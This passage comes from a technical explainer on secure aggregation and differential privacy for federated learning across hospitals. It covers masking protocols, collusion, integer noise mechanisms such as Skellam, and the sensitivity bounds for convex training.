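This recovery step creates a new risk, because hospital 3's message may only be late. If the 63 arrives after the server has worked out the masks, the server can compute 63 + 81 + 64 = 208, or 8 modulo 100, which is the hospital's private entry. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each hospital add a second mask, generated from its own seed, and share that seed in the same way as its private key. The other hospitals release their shares of a hospital's private key if it has dropped out, or of its seed if it has delivered its message. Honest hospitals never release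 both for the same hospital.

A malicious server might still tell some hospitals that hospital 3 has dropped out and others that it has not, to collect both secrets. To prevent this, the hospitals sign the list of those that delivered and check that enough others have signed the same list. The threshold also has to be high enough. Among 100 hospitals, a threshold of 51 is enough against a server acting alone, because there cannot be two separate groups of 51. If up to 33 hospitals may collude with the server, the threshold has to be 67. The server would then need 34 honest hospitals for each secret, or 68 in total, and only 67 are honest. With this threshold, every sum the server learns includes at least 34 honest hospitals, and the protocol still works if 33 hospitals drop out.

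To protect against a malicious server, the hospitals must also verify one another's keys. Otherwise the server could pose as 99 of the hospitals and receive all the shares of the remaining hospital's key. A hundred hospitals can check their keys in advance more easily than millions of phones can. Even with verified keys, the protocol does not stop a hospital from doubling its gradient or sending malformed messages that make the round fail. Bonawitz and colleagues left both problems to later work.

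### What the masks cost

In a simulation with 500 clients and vectors of 100,000 entries, Bonawitz and colleagues measured 0.85 seconds of computing per client and 2 seconds for the server. The server's time rose to 62 seconds when 10 per cent of the clients dropped out and 143 seconds when 30 per cent did, because the server has to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with every remaining one. A complete round between distant data centres took about 15 seconds with almost no dropouts. At that speed, 100 rounds of training would take 25 minutes, which is short enough to be practical for hospitals.

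Secure aggregation also adds only modest data traffic. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. The same formula gives a factor of 1.45 for 100 hospitals. For a logistic regression with 123 parameters, each hospital would transfer about 23 kilobytes per round, nearly all of it keys and shares.

All these figures assume semi-honest participants, though Bonawitz and colleagues expect protection against malicious ones to add little to them. The main difficulty is scale, because the server's work can grow with the square of the number of clients. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduces this work by having each client share masks with only a small random group of others.

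### Other ways to compute the sum

The hospitals can split their entries between two servers instead of using masks. The first hospital splits its 12 into two random-looking numbers that add up to 12 modulo 100, such as 71 and 41, and sends one to each server. The others split 95 into 20 and 75, and 8 into 55 and 53. The first server's numbers add up to 46 and the second's to 69, modulo 100. These totals add up to 115, or 15 modulo 100, as before. The arithmetic takes very little computation, but the hospitals have to trust the two operators not to compare what they receive. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* uses two such servers and also filters out suspicious updates, but it reveals how similar the parties' updates are.

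With additively homomorphic encryption, a server can combine encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum without being able to read any of them. All the hospitals encrypt with the same public key, and they decrypt only the total. If each hospital held the full decryption key, one hospital working with the server could read every gradient. Threshold encryption therefore splits the key so that decryption requires several hospitals. *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning* (Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021) carries out all of gradient descent under this kind of encryption. Its system keeps a party's data secret even if all the others collude, as long as everyone follows the protocol.

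General secure computation can evaluate any function, so it can be used to train a complete model. It uses techniques such as garbled circuits, which encrypt a calculation one logical operation at a time. Capano and colleagues found that training entirely on encrypted data can be 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. Computing only a sum in secret requires much simpler techniques.

In DisAgg, a protocol that Mehmood and colleagues presented in 2026, a small committee of clients does the adding. Each of the remaining clients splits its update into shares and sends one encrypted share to each committee member. The members add up the shares they receive, and the server reconstructs the total from these partial sums. No one has to remove masks, and the server can still recover the total if a few committee members drop out.

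With 100,000 clients and vectors of 100,000 entries, DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA, the best earlier protocol. Mehmood and colleagues measured the computing time but estimated transfer times from typical 5G speeds. With shorter vectors the gain was smaller. DisAgg was 3.2 times as fast for 10,000 entries and only 10 per cent faster for 1,000. With a million clients and a million parameters, DisAgg's fastest configuration requires each committee member to download more than 12 gigabytes per round, compared with 32 megabytes under OPA. Using a larger committee reduces this to 269 megabytes per member, and DisAgg is still three times as fast as OPA.

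| Approach | A party's gradient stays secret if | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks | the number of parties colluding with the server stays below the limit set by the threshold | a seed for every pair, and slow recovery from dropouts |
| Shares sent to two servers | the two operators do not collude | two full-length uploads per party |
| Threshold homomorphic encryption | too few key holders collude to decrypt it | heavy computation on encrypted numbers |
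| General secure computation | the chosen protocol's limit on collusion holds; the strictest protocols need only one honest party | up to 1,000 times the time of ordinary training, if all of it is encrypted |
| DisAgg | few committee members collude and nobody rigs their selection | large downloads for committee members |

Pairwise masks are already fast enough for 100 hospitals. Mehmood and colleagues tested DisAgg with at least 1,000 clients, so their results do not show whether a group of hospitals would benefit from it.

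### How far can one record move the average?

A secure sum also reduces the noise needed for differential privacy. Jayaraman and colleagues calculated the reduction in 2018 for gradient descent in which every party uses all its records at each step.

Suppose that no single record's gradient is longer than G. Replacing one record exchanges one vector of length at most G for another, so it moves the sum of a hospital's n gradients by at most 2G and their average by at most 2G/n. The other hospitals' gradients do not change. Averaging over all m hospitals therefore divides the movement by m, which gives a sensitivity of

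Δ = 2G/(mn).

Under the zCDP rules, one step with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ costs Δ²/(2σ²), and T steps cost

ρ = T · Δ²/(2σ²) = 2G²T/(m²n²σ²).

In the conversion formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), the first term is much smaller than the second when ε is small. Jayaraman and colleagues drop it and get ρ ≈ ε²/(4 ln(1/δ)). Setting the two expressions for ρ equal and solving for the variance gives

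σ² = 8G²T ln(1/δ)/(m²n²ε²).

The approximation makes the noise slightly too small. For a target of ε = 0.5 with δ = 0.001, the true ε is 0.509, and the hospitals would need about 2 per cent more noise to reach 0.5.

The proof by Jayaraman and colleagues covers the final model and all the intermediate ones that participants see, although a reviewer objected that the theorem covers only the final model. The intermediate models are covered because the proof adds up the privacy losses of all T noisy gradients, and anyone can compute the models from those gradients. Jayaraman and colleagues also show that the model after t steps has a privacy parameter of ε√(t/T), so half of ε is used up after a quarter of the steps.

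### Noise before or after averaging

Without secure aggregation, each hospital has to protect its own gradient before sending it. That gradient has a sensitivity of 2G/n, which is m times that of the joint average, so each hospital needs to add noise with a standard deviation of mσ. Averaging the m independent noise terms divides the standard deviation by √m, leaving mσ/√m = √m · σ, compared with σ when noise is added once after averaging.

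Jayaraman and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 parties holding 500 records each, 100 steps, ε = 0.5 and G = 1. Their comparison leaves out a constant and the factor ln(1/δ), so its values are too low. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient.

| When the noise enters | Published comparison | Full formula, δ = 0.001 | Full formula, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
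|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging, at each hospital | 5.66 × 10⁻³ | 29.7 × 10⁻³ | 42.1 × 10⁻³ |
| After averaging, once | 0.57 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |

The omission does not affect the ratio, which is √100 = 10 in every column. Without secure aggregation, each hospital would need 5,000 records instead of 500 to reach the lower noise level. The saving grows with the number of parties, from a factor of 1.4 for two hospitals to a factor of 100 for 10,000 phones.

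Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the gain to adding the noise inside a secure computation. They told a reviewer that the key difference is whether the noise is added before or after averaging. Secure computation lets the parties add it after averaging without a trusted curator, provided they can generate noise that none of them knows.

### When the hospitals differ in size

The formula above assumes hospitals of equal size. Jayaraman and colleagues weight every hospital equally, so if the sizes differ, a record in a hospital with nⱼ records can move the joint average by up to 2G/(mnⱼ). The noise must be large enough to protect records in the smallest hospital, where this bound is largest, so that hospital's size replaces n in the formula.

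If one of the 100 hospitals has 50 records instead of 500, the total number of records falls by less than 1 per cent, but the noise becomes ten times as large. Excluding that hospital would improve accuracy.

The hospitals can avoid the problem by summing their gradients over records instead of averaging them, then dividing the joint sum by the total number of records N. Every record then has the same influence, and the sensitivity is 2G/N. The method needs no extra privacy noise for N, because replacing a record doesn't change the total. Melissa Chase and colleagues proposed it in 2017.

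### Adding noise once to the finished models

In the other method of Jayaraman and colleagues, each party trains a complete model on its own data. The parties then average their models securely and add noise once. This method, called output perturbation, needs one secure computation instead of one for every step.

The sensitivity follows from strong convexity. Let λ be the strength of the penalty on large parameters, so that the gradient of a hospital's loss changes by at least λ per unit of movement in θ. Replacing one of n records changes this gradient by at most 2G/n at any point. The minimum can therefore move by at most 2G/(nλ), and the average of m local minima by at most 2G/(mnλ). This argument doesn't work for a nonconvex loss, because a small change in the data can lead training to a completely different minimum.

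Jayaraman and colleagues improved on the method in *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers* (Pathak, Rane and Raj, 2010). The earlier method already averaged local models and added noise only once, but it set the noise by how far one party's model can move, although averaging m models divides this movement by m. The noise is therefore m times as large as necessary, and adding more hospitals of the same size does not reduce it.

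Their protocol is also awkward because the smallest party determines the noise. The parties want to conceal how many records they have, so they and an untrusted curator shuffle and compare encrypted or split versions of these counts until the curator finds the smallest dataset without learning whose it is. Every party then draws noise suited to the size of its own dataset. An encrypted selector keeps the smallest party's noise and cancels the rest, and no one learns whose noise went into the final model.

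For 100 parties with 500 records each, ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the noise scale is 0.8 in the method of Pathak and colleagues, 0.08 if each party adds noise to its own model before averaging, and 0.008 in the method of Jayaraman and colleagues. These values are not comparable with those for gradient perturbation, because these methods add noise to the parameters once, while gradient perturbation adds noise at every step and multiplies it by the step size.

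One reviewer doubted that the comparison with Pathak and colleagues was fair, because the two papers measure changes in the model differently. Pathak and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all the parameters, while Jayaraman and colleagues use the Euclidean length of the change. For a model with 122 parameters, the first measure can be up to 11 times the second. The difference also affects the noise, because parties that draw independent Laplace noise for each parameter have to use the larger measure. The factor of m is unaffected, since averaging divides both measures by m.

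Averaging local models also causes an error unrelated to privacy, because the average of the local minima is generally not the minimum of the joint loss. Pathak and colleagues proved that the two are at most (m − 1)/(nλ) apart if every record has length at most 1, where n is the number of records the smallest party holds. In the example with 100 parties, this bound is about 20, which is too large to be useful.

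The conditions in their own experiment were much more favourable. They divided 32,561 census records among five parties and trained a classifier to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With equal parties and λ = 1, the bound is only 0.0006. As ε increased towards 0.4, the test error approached that of a classifier trained on the pooled data. The error was consistently higher when the smallest party had only 15 or 10 per cent of the records, as the theory predicts.

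### What the experiments found

Jayaraman and colleagues tested their methods on three public datasets. For the two main ones, KDDCup99 and KDDCup98, they used 50,000 records for training and 20,000 for testing. On KDDCup99, they used logistic regression with 122 features to detect denial-of-service attacks among network connections. On KDDCup98, they used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, to predict how much American veterans would donate. The third dataset, Adult, contains census records. They used it for a second classification task, and the results were similar to those on KDDCup99. The privacy parameters were ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, and training took up to 1,500 steps.

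Jayaraman and colleagues divided the 50,000 training records of each KDDCup dataset among 100, 1,000 and 50,000 parties, so in the last case each party had a single record. The table shows the typical length of the whole noise vector in one step, calculated with their full formula for the classification task. For comparison, a record's gradient has a length of at most 1.

| Parties | Records per party | Noise added after averaging | Noise added before averaging |
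|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.13 | 28 |

The amount of noise added after averaging depends only on the total number of records, so splitting the same records among more parties doesn't change it. If the noise is added before averaging instead, it exceeds the maximum gradient norm even with 100 parties.

The results measured with 1,000 parties fit this pattern. Jayaraman and colleagues report the optimality gap, which is the excess risk on the training data. In the classification task, gradient perturbation reached a gap on the order of 0.001 within 500 steps, which is small compared with the loss of about 0.69 for a logistic regression that has learned nothing. Its test accuracy was only about 0.0001 below that of the best model trained without privacy. Output perturbation did about as well, and the methods that add noise before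 averaging were worse by orders of magnitude. An earlier method by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal came close to the new ones, but its ε = 0.5 applies to each step rather than to the whole training.

In the regression task, gradient perturbation again reached a gap on the order of 0.001, and its test error was about 0.01 higher than the best non-private model's. Output perturbation did less well here because averaging local models introduced error, but it was still far better than earlier methods of the same type.

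These results use a weak δ of 0.001. With 50,000 training records, that would allow 50 records to be fully exposed in the worst case. A δ of 10⁻⁶ would be more appropriate and would increase the gradient noise by a factor of √2, much less than the tenfold reduction from secure aggregation with 100 parties.

The privacy guarantee also assumes that no gradient is longer than G = 1, an assumption another reviewer questioned. It holds for logistic regression, because the gradient is (p − y)x, the error p − y lies between −1 and 1, and Jayaraman and colleagues scale each record x to a length of at most 1. In ridge regression, the gradient grows with the prediction error, which has no upper limit unless the parameters and outcomes are bounded. The hospitals would have to enforce such bounds or clip the gradients before relying on the stated ε.

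## Who generates the noise, and what happens if parties collude?

Privacy noise protects patients only from people who don't know its value. If one hospital drew the noise for all 100, it could subtract it from the published average and recover the exact average. The hospitals therefore need noise that none of them knows. Capano and colleagues classify 22 published designs that combine cryptography with differential privacy, and these designs obtain such noise in three ways.

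### Joint noise, noise shares and noise from a helper

A few servers can draw the noise together inside the secure computation. Each server supplies random bits, and the protocol combines them so that the result is random if at least one server chose its bits honestly. A secure circuit can then turn two uniform random numbers u₁ and u₂ into a normal one, √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂). The servers multiply this by σ and add it to the secret sum before revealing the result. The error is the same as with a trusted curator, but every parameter needs a fresh noise value in every round, and secure circuits compute logarithms and cosines slowly.

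Noise shares, which date back to 2006 work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, avoid these circuits. Each of the m parties adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²/m to its own gradient before masking it, so the sum contains noise with variance σ². Systems with pairwise masks must use noise shares because the noise has to be in the sum before the masks cancel and the server obtains it.

A semi-trusted server can also draw the noise alone, encrypt it, and send it to the servers that add it. This helper may see either the noise or the noisy result, but not both. The Drynx system reduces the trust this requires. The helper encrypts a list of noise values, other servers shuffle the list, and the system uses the first value in the shuffled list. The helper can guess which value was used with a probability of one divided by the length of the list.

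Capano and colleagues timed these arrangements for a small neural network with about 90,000 parameters and 100 clients on a local network.

| Who draws the noise | Designs among the 22 | Time per training step | Protection fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, jointly | 4 | 3.11 seconds | more servers collude than the protocol allows |
| Each party or server, in shares | 17 | 0.25 seconds | colluders know too many of the shares |
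| A semi-trusted server | 1 | about 10 per cent more than with shares | the server that drew the noise sees the result |

Three of the four joint designs draw Gaussian noise for gradients: Melissa Chase and colleagues (2017), Jayaraman and colleagues (2018) and Iwahana and colleagues (2022). The fourth adds noise once to the finished model. Noise shares are far more common because they take almost no computation, but each party knows its own share.

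### Subtracting the shares

Suppose only k of the m parties are honest, and the others pool their noise shares and subtract them from the published sum. The remaining noise has variance kσ²/m. Since ρ is inversely proportional to the variance, ρ grows by a factor of m/k.

The parties can compensate for collusion by each adding noise with variance σ²/k, where k is the number of honest parties, so that the honest parties' noise alone has total variance σ². With m parties in all, the total variance is then mσ²/k, and the standard deviation is √(m/k) times as large as it would be if everyone were honest.

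The table applies this to the count of diabetics among the 100 hospitals' patients, with a target of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Honest hospitals | Actual ε with shares of σ²/100 | Standard deviation after compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.4 patients |
| 50 | 1.4 | 7.6 patients |
| 34 | 1.7 | 9.2 patients |
| 10 | 3.3 | 17 patients |
| 1 | 11.6 | 54 patients |

A single curious hospital weakens privacy very little, since subtracting its one share of the noise out of 100 raises ε only to 1.005. Protection against 99 colluders requires every hospital to add the full amount of noise, as in the local arrangement, which eliminates the tenfold saving from secure aggregation.

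Dropouts reduce the noise in the same way, because a hospital that drops out doesn't contribute its share. To tolerate t colluders and s dropouts, the hospitals have to set k = m − t − s. The masking protocol in the previous section tolerated up to 33 colluders and 33 dropouts. For the noise to tolerate the same numbers, the hospitals need k = 34, which increases the error by 71 per cent.

Published designs make very different assumptions about k. *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Stevens, Skalka and colleagues, 2021) assumes an honest majority, and its privacy guarantee already allows for the loss of half the noise variance. *Skellam Mixture Mechanism* (Bao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that no two participants collude. According to Capano and colleagues, most federated designs that add noise to gradients do not account for collusion. Their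 stated ε therefore holds only if participants do not reveal their noise shares to each other or anyone else.

Allowing for colluders can greatly reduce accuracy. Capano and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 100 clients per round. At ε = 1, accuracy was 87 per cent with central noise, 80 per cent with noise shares that allowed for 50 colluders, and 15 per cent with shares that allowed for 99. At ε = 8, the figures were 90, 88 and 73 per cent. Local noise gave 40 per cent at ε = 1, compared with 15 per cent for shares that allowed for 99 colluders, although the formula requires full noise from every client in both cases. The difference probably comes from how the two runs were set up.

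One remedy is to keep the parties from knowing their own noise shares. Each client receives several encrypted noise values drawn by other clients and picks one without being able to read it. The work grows with the number of clients and the number of values per client, so designs use this method only for output perturbation, which adds noise once.

Another remedy is to have fewer parties generate the noise. If the hospitals split their gradients between two servers, as described in the previous section, each server can add noise with the full variance σ² to its partial sum. The total variance is then 2σ², regardless of the number of hospitals. The error in the count of diabetics would be 7.6 patients, and the guarantee would hold even if 99 hospitals and one of the servers colluded. The two server operators must not collude with each other, but this way of computing the sum already requires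 that.

### Why the noise consists of whole numbers

Masking works on a finite set of integers, so the noise that the hospitals add beforehand must also be integer-valued, which Gaussian noise is not.

A trusted curator could add Gaussian noise to the sum and round the result, since further processing of a private result does not weaken the privacy guarantee. In *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*, Kalinin and Pagh (2026) use this fact for a single organisation that trains on its own data. They round the noisy output to a randomly shifted grid and keep the privacy guarantee of the Gaussian mechanism.

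Data holders who add noise shares can't do the same, because each must round before the summation. The sum of 100 rounded Gaussian shares is not a rounded Gaussian. Bao and colleagues point out that the usual privacy proof therefore no longer applies, and that earlier distributed designs largely neglected the problem. The solution is to draw each share from a distribution on the integers and prove a privacy guarantee for their sum.

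### From two gradients to one noisy sum

*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) describes a complete procedure of this kind. The example below uses two hospitals, a model with four parameters, a clipping threshold of 1, a scale of 25 and a modulus of 100.

| Step | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the gradient | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0, 0) |
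| Clip to length 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| Rotate | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3) |
| Multiply by 25 | (12.5, 12.5, 12.5, 12.5) | (7.5, −7.5, 7.5, −7.5) |
| Round at random | (12, 13, 13, 12) | (8, −7, 7, −8) |
| Add a share of integer noise | (13, 11, 13, 13) | (7, −7, 9, −9) |
| Reduce modulo 100 | (13, 11, 13, 13) | (7, 93, 9, 91) |

The hospitals then mask these numbers and send them to the server, which learns only their sum modulo 100, (20, 4, 22, 4). The server divides this sum by 25 and reverses the rotation to get (1.00, 0.68, −0.04, −0.04). The exact sum of the clipped gradients is (1, 0.6, 0, 0), and the differences come from noise and rounding.

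The rotation spreads each gradient evenly over all its entries, so a single large entry is unlikely to exceed the modulus. All hospitals flip the signs of the same randomly chosen entries (none, in this example) and then multiply by a fixed matrix whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. The rotation does not change a gradient's length, so it does not affect the sensitivity.

The rounding is random so that the result is correct on average. For example, an entry of 42.3 becomes 42 with 70 per cent probability and 43 with 30 per cent probability. But rounding can make a vector much longer. Bao and colleagues give the example of a gradient whose entries are all 0.01. With 10,000 entries its length is 1, but there is a tiny chance that every entry rounds up to 1, which would make the length 100. Since the noise has to cover the worst case, it would have to be 100 times as large.

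To avoid this, each party rounds again until the length falls below a limit L, given by

L² = ℓ² + d/4 + √(2 ln(1/β)) · (ℓ + √d/2),

where ℓ is the largest possible length before rounding and β bounds the chance that one attempt fails. Agarwal and colleagues use β = 0.61. For ℓ = 1 and d = 10,000 the limit is still 50.5, but if the parties first multiply the gradient by 1,000, it exceeds the original length by only 0.2 per cent. A finer grid therefore needs less extra noise but more bits per entry. Rejecting long vectors also introduces a slight bias.

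Agarwal and colleagues designed the procedure to protect a client's entire update. Hospitals that want to protect single records would clip each record's gradient, sum the clipped gradients and apply the remaining steps to the total. Kalinin and Pagh note that random rounding can raise the sensitivity by as much as √d grid steps. With 10,000 parameters and a scale of 1,000, a sensitivity of 2 would rise to at most 2.1.

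### Which integer noise?

Kairouz and colleagues use the discrete Gaussian, which gives each whole number z a probability proportional to exp(−z²/2σ²). A sum of discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, so their privacy bound includes an additional term

τ = 10 · Σ exp(−2π²σ² · k/(k + 1)), with the sum running over k from 1 to m − 1,

where σ is the standard deviation of one share in grid steps. With 10,000 parties and σ = 0.5, τ is over 700 and the bound is useless. With σ = 2, τ is less than 10⁻¹⁵. The parties can therefore solve the problem by using a finer grid, again at the cost of more bits.

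The Skellam distribution avoids the additional term. A Skellam variable is the difference between two independent Poisson variables, which are random counts. Sums of independent Poisson variables are Poisson, so sums of independent Skellam variables are Skellam, and the parties can split the noise into any number of shares without changing the distribution of the total. Standard software can also draw Poisson samples, whereas the discrete Gaussian needs a special sampler.

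Agarwal and colleagues proved a privacy bound for Skellam noise that is close to the Gaussian one. They use Rényi differential privacy, which is similar to zCDP but sets a separate limit for each α. For a single number with sensitivity Δ and noise variance μ, the limit is

αΔ²/(2μ) + min{((2α − 1)Δ² + 6Δ)/(4μ²), 3Δ/(2μ)}.

The first term is the Gaussian limit. For the count of diabetics at ε = 1, the second term adds about 4 per cent if the grid spacing is one patient and less than 0.04 per cent if it is a tenth of a patient.

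The Poisson-binomial mechanism, which Chen, Özgür and Kairouz proposed in 2022, uses random coin tosses instead of adding noise to the gradient. For every gradient entry g, each of the m parties tosses a biased coin b times and reports the number of heads. The probability of heads is 1/2 + θg/K, where K is the largest possible absolute value of an entry and θ is at most 1/4. If g/K = 0.4 and θ = 1/4, for example, heads comes up 60 per cent of the time. The server subtracts the mb/2 heads expected from fair coins from the total and rescales the rest. The result is correct on average, and because the total can't exceed mb, a modulus larger than mb prevents wrap-around errors.

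| Mechanism | What happens when the parties' outputs are added | Accuracy | Bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed discrete Gaussian | The noise is only approximately discrete Gaussian | Nearly the same as central noise | Fewer than 16 |
| Skellam | The noise is exactly Skellam | The same as Gaussian noise in tests | 16 are enough |
| Poisson-binomial | The total number of heads stays between 0 and mb | Correct on average | Enough for a number up to mb, for instance 11 for 100 parties and 16 tosses |

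Agarwal and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between Skellam and discrete Gaussian noise in tests on handwriting, Shakespeare's plays and questions from a programming forum. Capano and colleagues prefer Skellam for noise shares because it is easier to generate. An older mechanism based on binomial noise is less attractive because its privacy loss can be infinite with a small probability.

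Bao and colleagues proposed a variant that accepts fractional gradients directly and draws its noise from a mixture of two shifted Skellam distributions. This removes the rounding step and the extra noise it required. They report consistently better models than with the earlier methods, particularly for large networks, where rounding does the most harm.

But Skellam noise is a poor choice for joint sampling. Programs for drawing discrete noise usually repeat a calculation until they find an acceptable value. The number of repetitions reveals something about that value, so a secure protocol must always run the maximum number. In tests by Capano and colleagues, three servers on a wide-area network took 19 seconds to draw ordinary Gaussian noise and 233 seconds to draw discrete Gaussian noise. Skellam noise took about 20 minutes even on a fast local network.

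Encryption can supply the noise. Stevens and colleagues hide a party's gradient v by sending v + As + e, where A is a public matrix, s is a short secret vector and e is a vector of small random errors that make it infeasible to work out s. The server adds up the messages and learns only the sum of the secrets, which it uses to remove the As terms. This leaves the sum of the gradients plus the sum of the errors, which serves as privacy noise. With 500 clients and vectors of 20,000 entries, each client sends 1.7 times as much data as without protection, compared with more than twice as much under the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues. Capano and colleagues mention a later objection that recovering the sum of the secrets may reveal some information about the secrets themselves.

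### Fewer bits, reused noise and dummy messages

Secure aggregation limits how far parties can compress their messages, because the server has to add up the messages without reading any of them. Chen (2022), in *The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation*, calculated this limit for a simple task in which each of m users holds one of d possible items and the server estimates how often each item occurs. A user can send the item's number in log d bits without secure aggregation, but has to send on the order of m log d bits with it.

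For 100 users and a million items, the first figure is 20 bits and the second about 2,000, apart from a constant factor. A naive protocol that sends a masked count for every item would need 6.6 million bits. Chen's private version matches a central curator's accuracy with the least communication possible. The bound assumes that each user holds a single item, so it doesn't apply to gradients, which usually have mostly nonzero entries.

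Parties can also reduce the total noise by subtracting part of one round's noise in the next. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent with variance σ², and the parties add z₁ in the first round and z₂ − z₁/2 in the second, the total is z₂ + z₁/2. Its variance is 1.25σ², compared with 2σ² for independent noise in each round. Each round needs somewhat more noise to give the same privacy, but the accumulated error still falls if the coefficients are well chosen.

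Someone has to subtract half of z₁ without knowing it. Hospitals that take part in every round could each store their share of z₁ and subtract half of it, but most phones take part in only a few rounds. In *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (2024), a single untrusted server stores encrypted sums from earlier rounds and can learn only specified linear combinations of them, so it can reuse old noise without seeing it.

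When a random batch of phones takes part in each round of training, an observer doesn't know whose data the server used, so less noise is needed. The usual proofs assume that the batch size is also secret, but the server can count the messages. In *Counting on Dummies*, Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) let phones send a random number of dummy messages, which contain only zeros and possibly a share of the noise. In their calculations, the remaining loss of privacy was below 1 per cent once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which would be roughly 100 dummies for batches of about 10,000 phones.

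### Noise that skips values

Privacy proofs for continuous noise assume infinitely precise numbers, but computers round them. In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that ordinary software for Laplace noise cannot produce certain outputs, and that an observer can use these gaps to reconstruct much of the data.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, found a related flaw in protocols for joint noise. Many of these protocols draw a standard noise value, round it to the secure computation's grid, and only then multiply it by the required scale. If the grid consists of whole numbers and the scale is 3, the noise is always a multiple of 3. Suppose the true count is either 212 or 213. A published value of 218 then rules out 213, because the noise would have to be 5, so the noise hides almost nothing despite having the required scale.

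Fu and Wang tested the samplers specified for Orchard, which answers statistical queries, and DP-BREM+, which trains models by federated learning. The released code for both omits the samplers, so Fu and Wang rebuilt them from the published descriptions. Their results therefore apply to the designs, not to systems in use.

In the test, an adversary who knows two datasets that differ in one record sees the noisy output and guesses which dataset produced it. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, and correctly drawn noise would allow a somewhat higher rate that depends on ε. The adversary was right almost every time for Orchard at ε = 0.5 or less per published value, and every time for DP-BREM+ at noise scales of 2 or more. In both cases, larger noise scales made the flaw worse because they skip more values.

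Fu and Wang close the gaps by drawing a whole number of grid steps directly at the required scale. They build this number from independent biased coin tosses, so every grid point is possible. Publishing results on the coarser grid would also close the gaps but lose accuracy, and computing the noise with extra digits would slow an already slow calculation further. Fu and Wang proved that the protocol for Laplace noise is secure even if all but one of the parties collude, provided everyone follows it. Because the parties can toss all the coins at once, the protocol was 190 to 1,317 times as fast as the flawed method in tests that simulated a wide-area network.

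Agarwal and colleagues' procedure does not have this flaw, because its parties draw integer noise at its final scale. Jayaraman and colleagues' 2018 protocol is not among the six that Fu and Wang list as vulnerable, but it also draws continuous noise inside a secure computation, so anyone using it should check whether rounding comes before scaling.

### Parties that cheat

So far the colluders have followed the protocol and subtracted their noise afterwards. A malicious hospital can instead leave out its share of the noise. The effect on the remaining noise is the same, and no one can detect the omission because the mask hides whether a message contains noise. Therefore, k must be the number of hospitals that both add their shares and keep them secret.

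If a hospital sends an unclipped gradient, the noise may be too small to hide its own patients' records. The privacy guarantee still holds for patients elsewhere because their hospitals have clipped their gradients, but an oversized gradient can ruin the joint model for everyone.

Cryptographic proofs can prevent this. A zero-knowledge proof lets a party show that a hidden number has a certain property without revealing the number. In Drynx, clients use such proofs to show that their updates lie within a permitted range, and servers use them to show that they added the updates correctly. This limits how much one party can move the sum.

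A range proof does not show that an update comes from real patients, so a dishonest hospital can still send any false gradient within the range. Whether training converges despite such gradients is a separate question. A bound on the hospital's total also doesn't show that it clipped each record. And since zero lies within any sensible range for noise, a range proof can't show that a hospital added its share. Parties who don't trust one another to add noise need to draw it jointly, with a protocol that is secure against malicious participants.

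### A guarantee that depends on cryptography

The definition of differential privacy covers observers with unlimited computing power. Secure aggregation can't offer this, because such an observer could work out the hospitals' private keys from their public ones and remove the masks. The combined system satisfies a weaker condition called computational differential privacy. For every efficient program T that reads everything the observer has seen and outputs 0 or 1,

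Pr[T(M(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(M(D′)) = 1] + δ + negl(κ).

Here κ measures the strength of the cryptography, for example the length of its keys. The term negl(κ) is the negligible chance that the cryptography fails, and it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of κ.

The restriction to efficient programs matters for medical records, which can stay sensitive for decades. Someone could store the hospitals' masked messages today and remove the masks if the key exchange is ever broken. A large quantum computer, for instance, could break Diffie–Hellman. Each message would then have only its own share of noise to protect it. In the diabetics example, shares of σ²/100 would give ε = 11.6, while the larger shares that allow for 66 colluders and dropouts would give about 6.3. To keep ε at 1 without relying on the cryptography, every hospital would have to add the full amount of noise itself.

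## What is proved when the loss is convex?

The hospitals now know how much noise they need, but not how much worse it will make their classifier. For convex losses, theorists have largely settled this question by bounding the excess risk of particular methods and proving that no private method can do much better in the worst case.

### How far one record moves the minimum

The noise in output perturbation must be scaled to the largest change that one record can cause in the trained parameters. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) calculated this change for objectives made λ-strongly convex by a penalty in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*.

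Let F and F′ be the objectives for two neighbouring datasets of N records, with minima at θ and θ′. The gradient of F′ is zero at θ′, and replacing one record changes the gradient by at most 2G/N, so the strong convexity of F gives

λ‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ ∇F(θ′) · (θ′ − θ) ≤ (2G/N) · ‖θ′ − θ‖.

Dividing both sides by λ‖θ′ − θ‖ gives

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ 2G/(Nλ).

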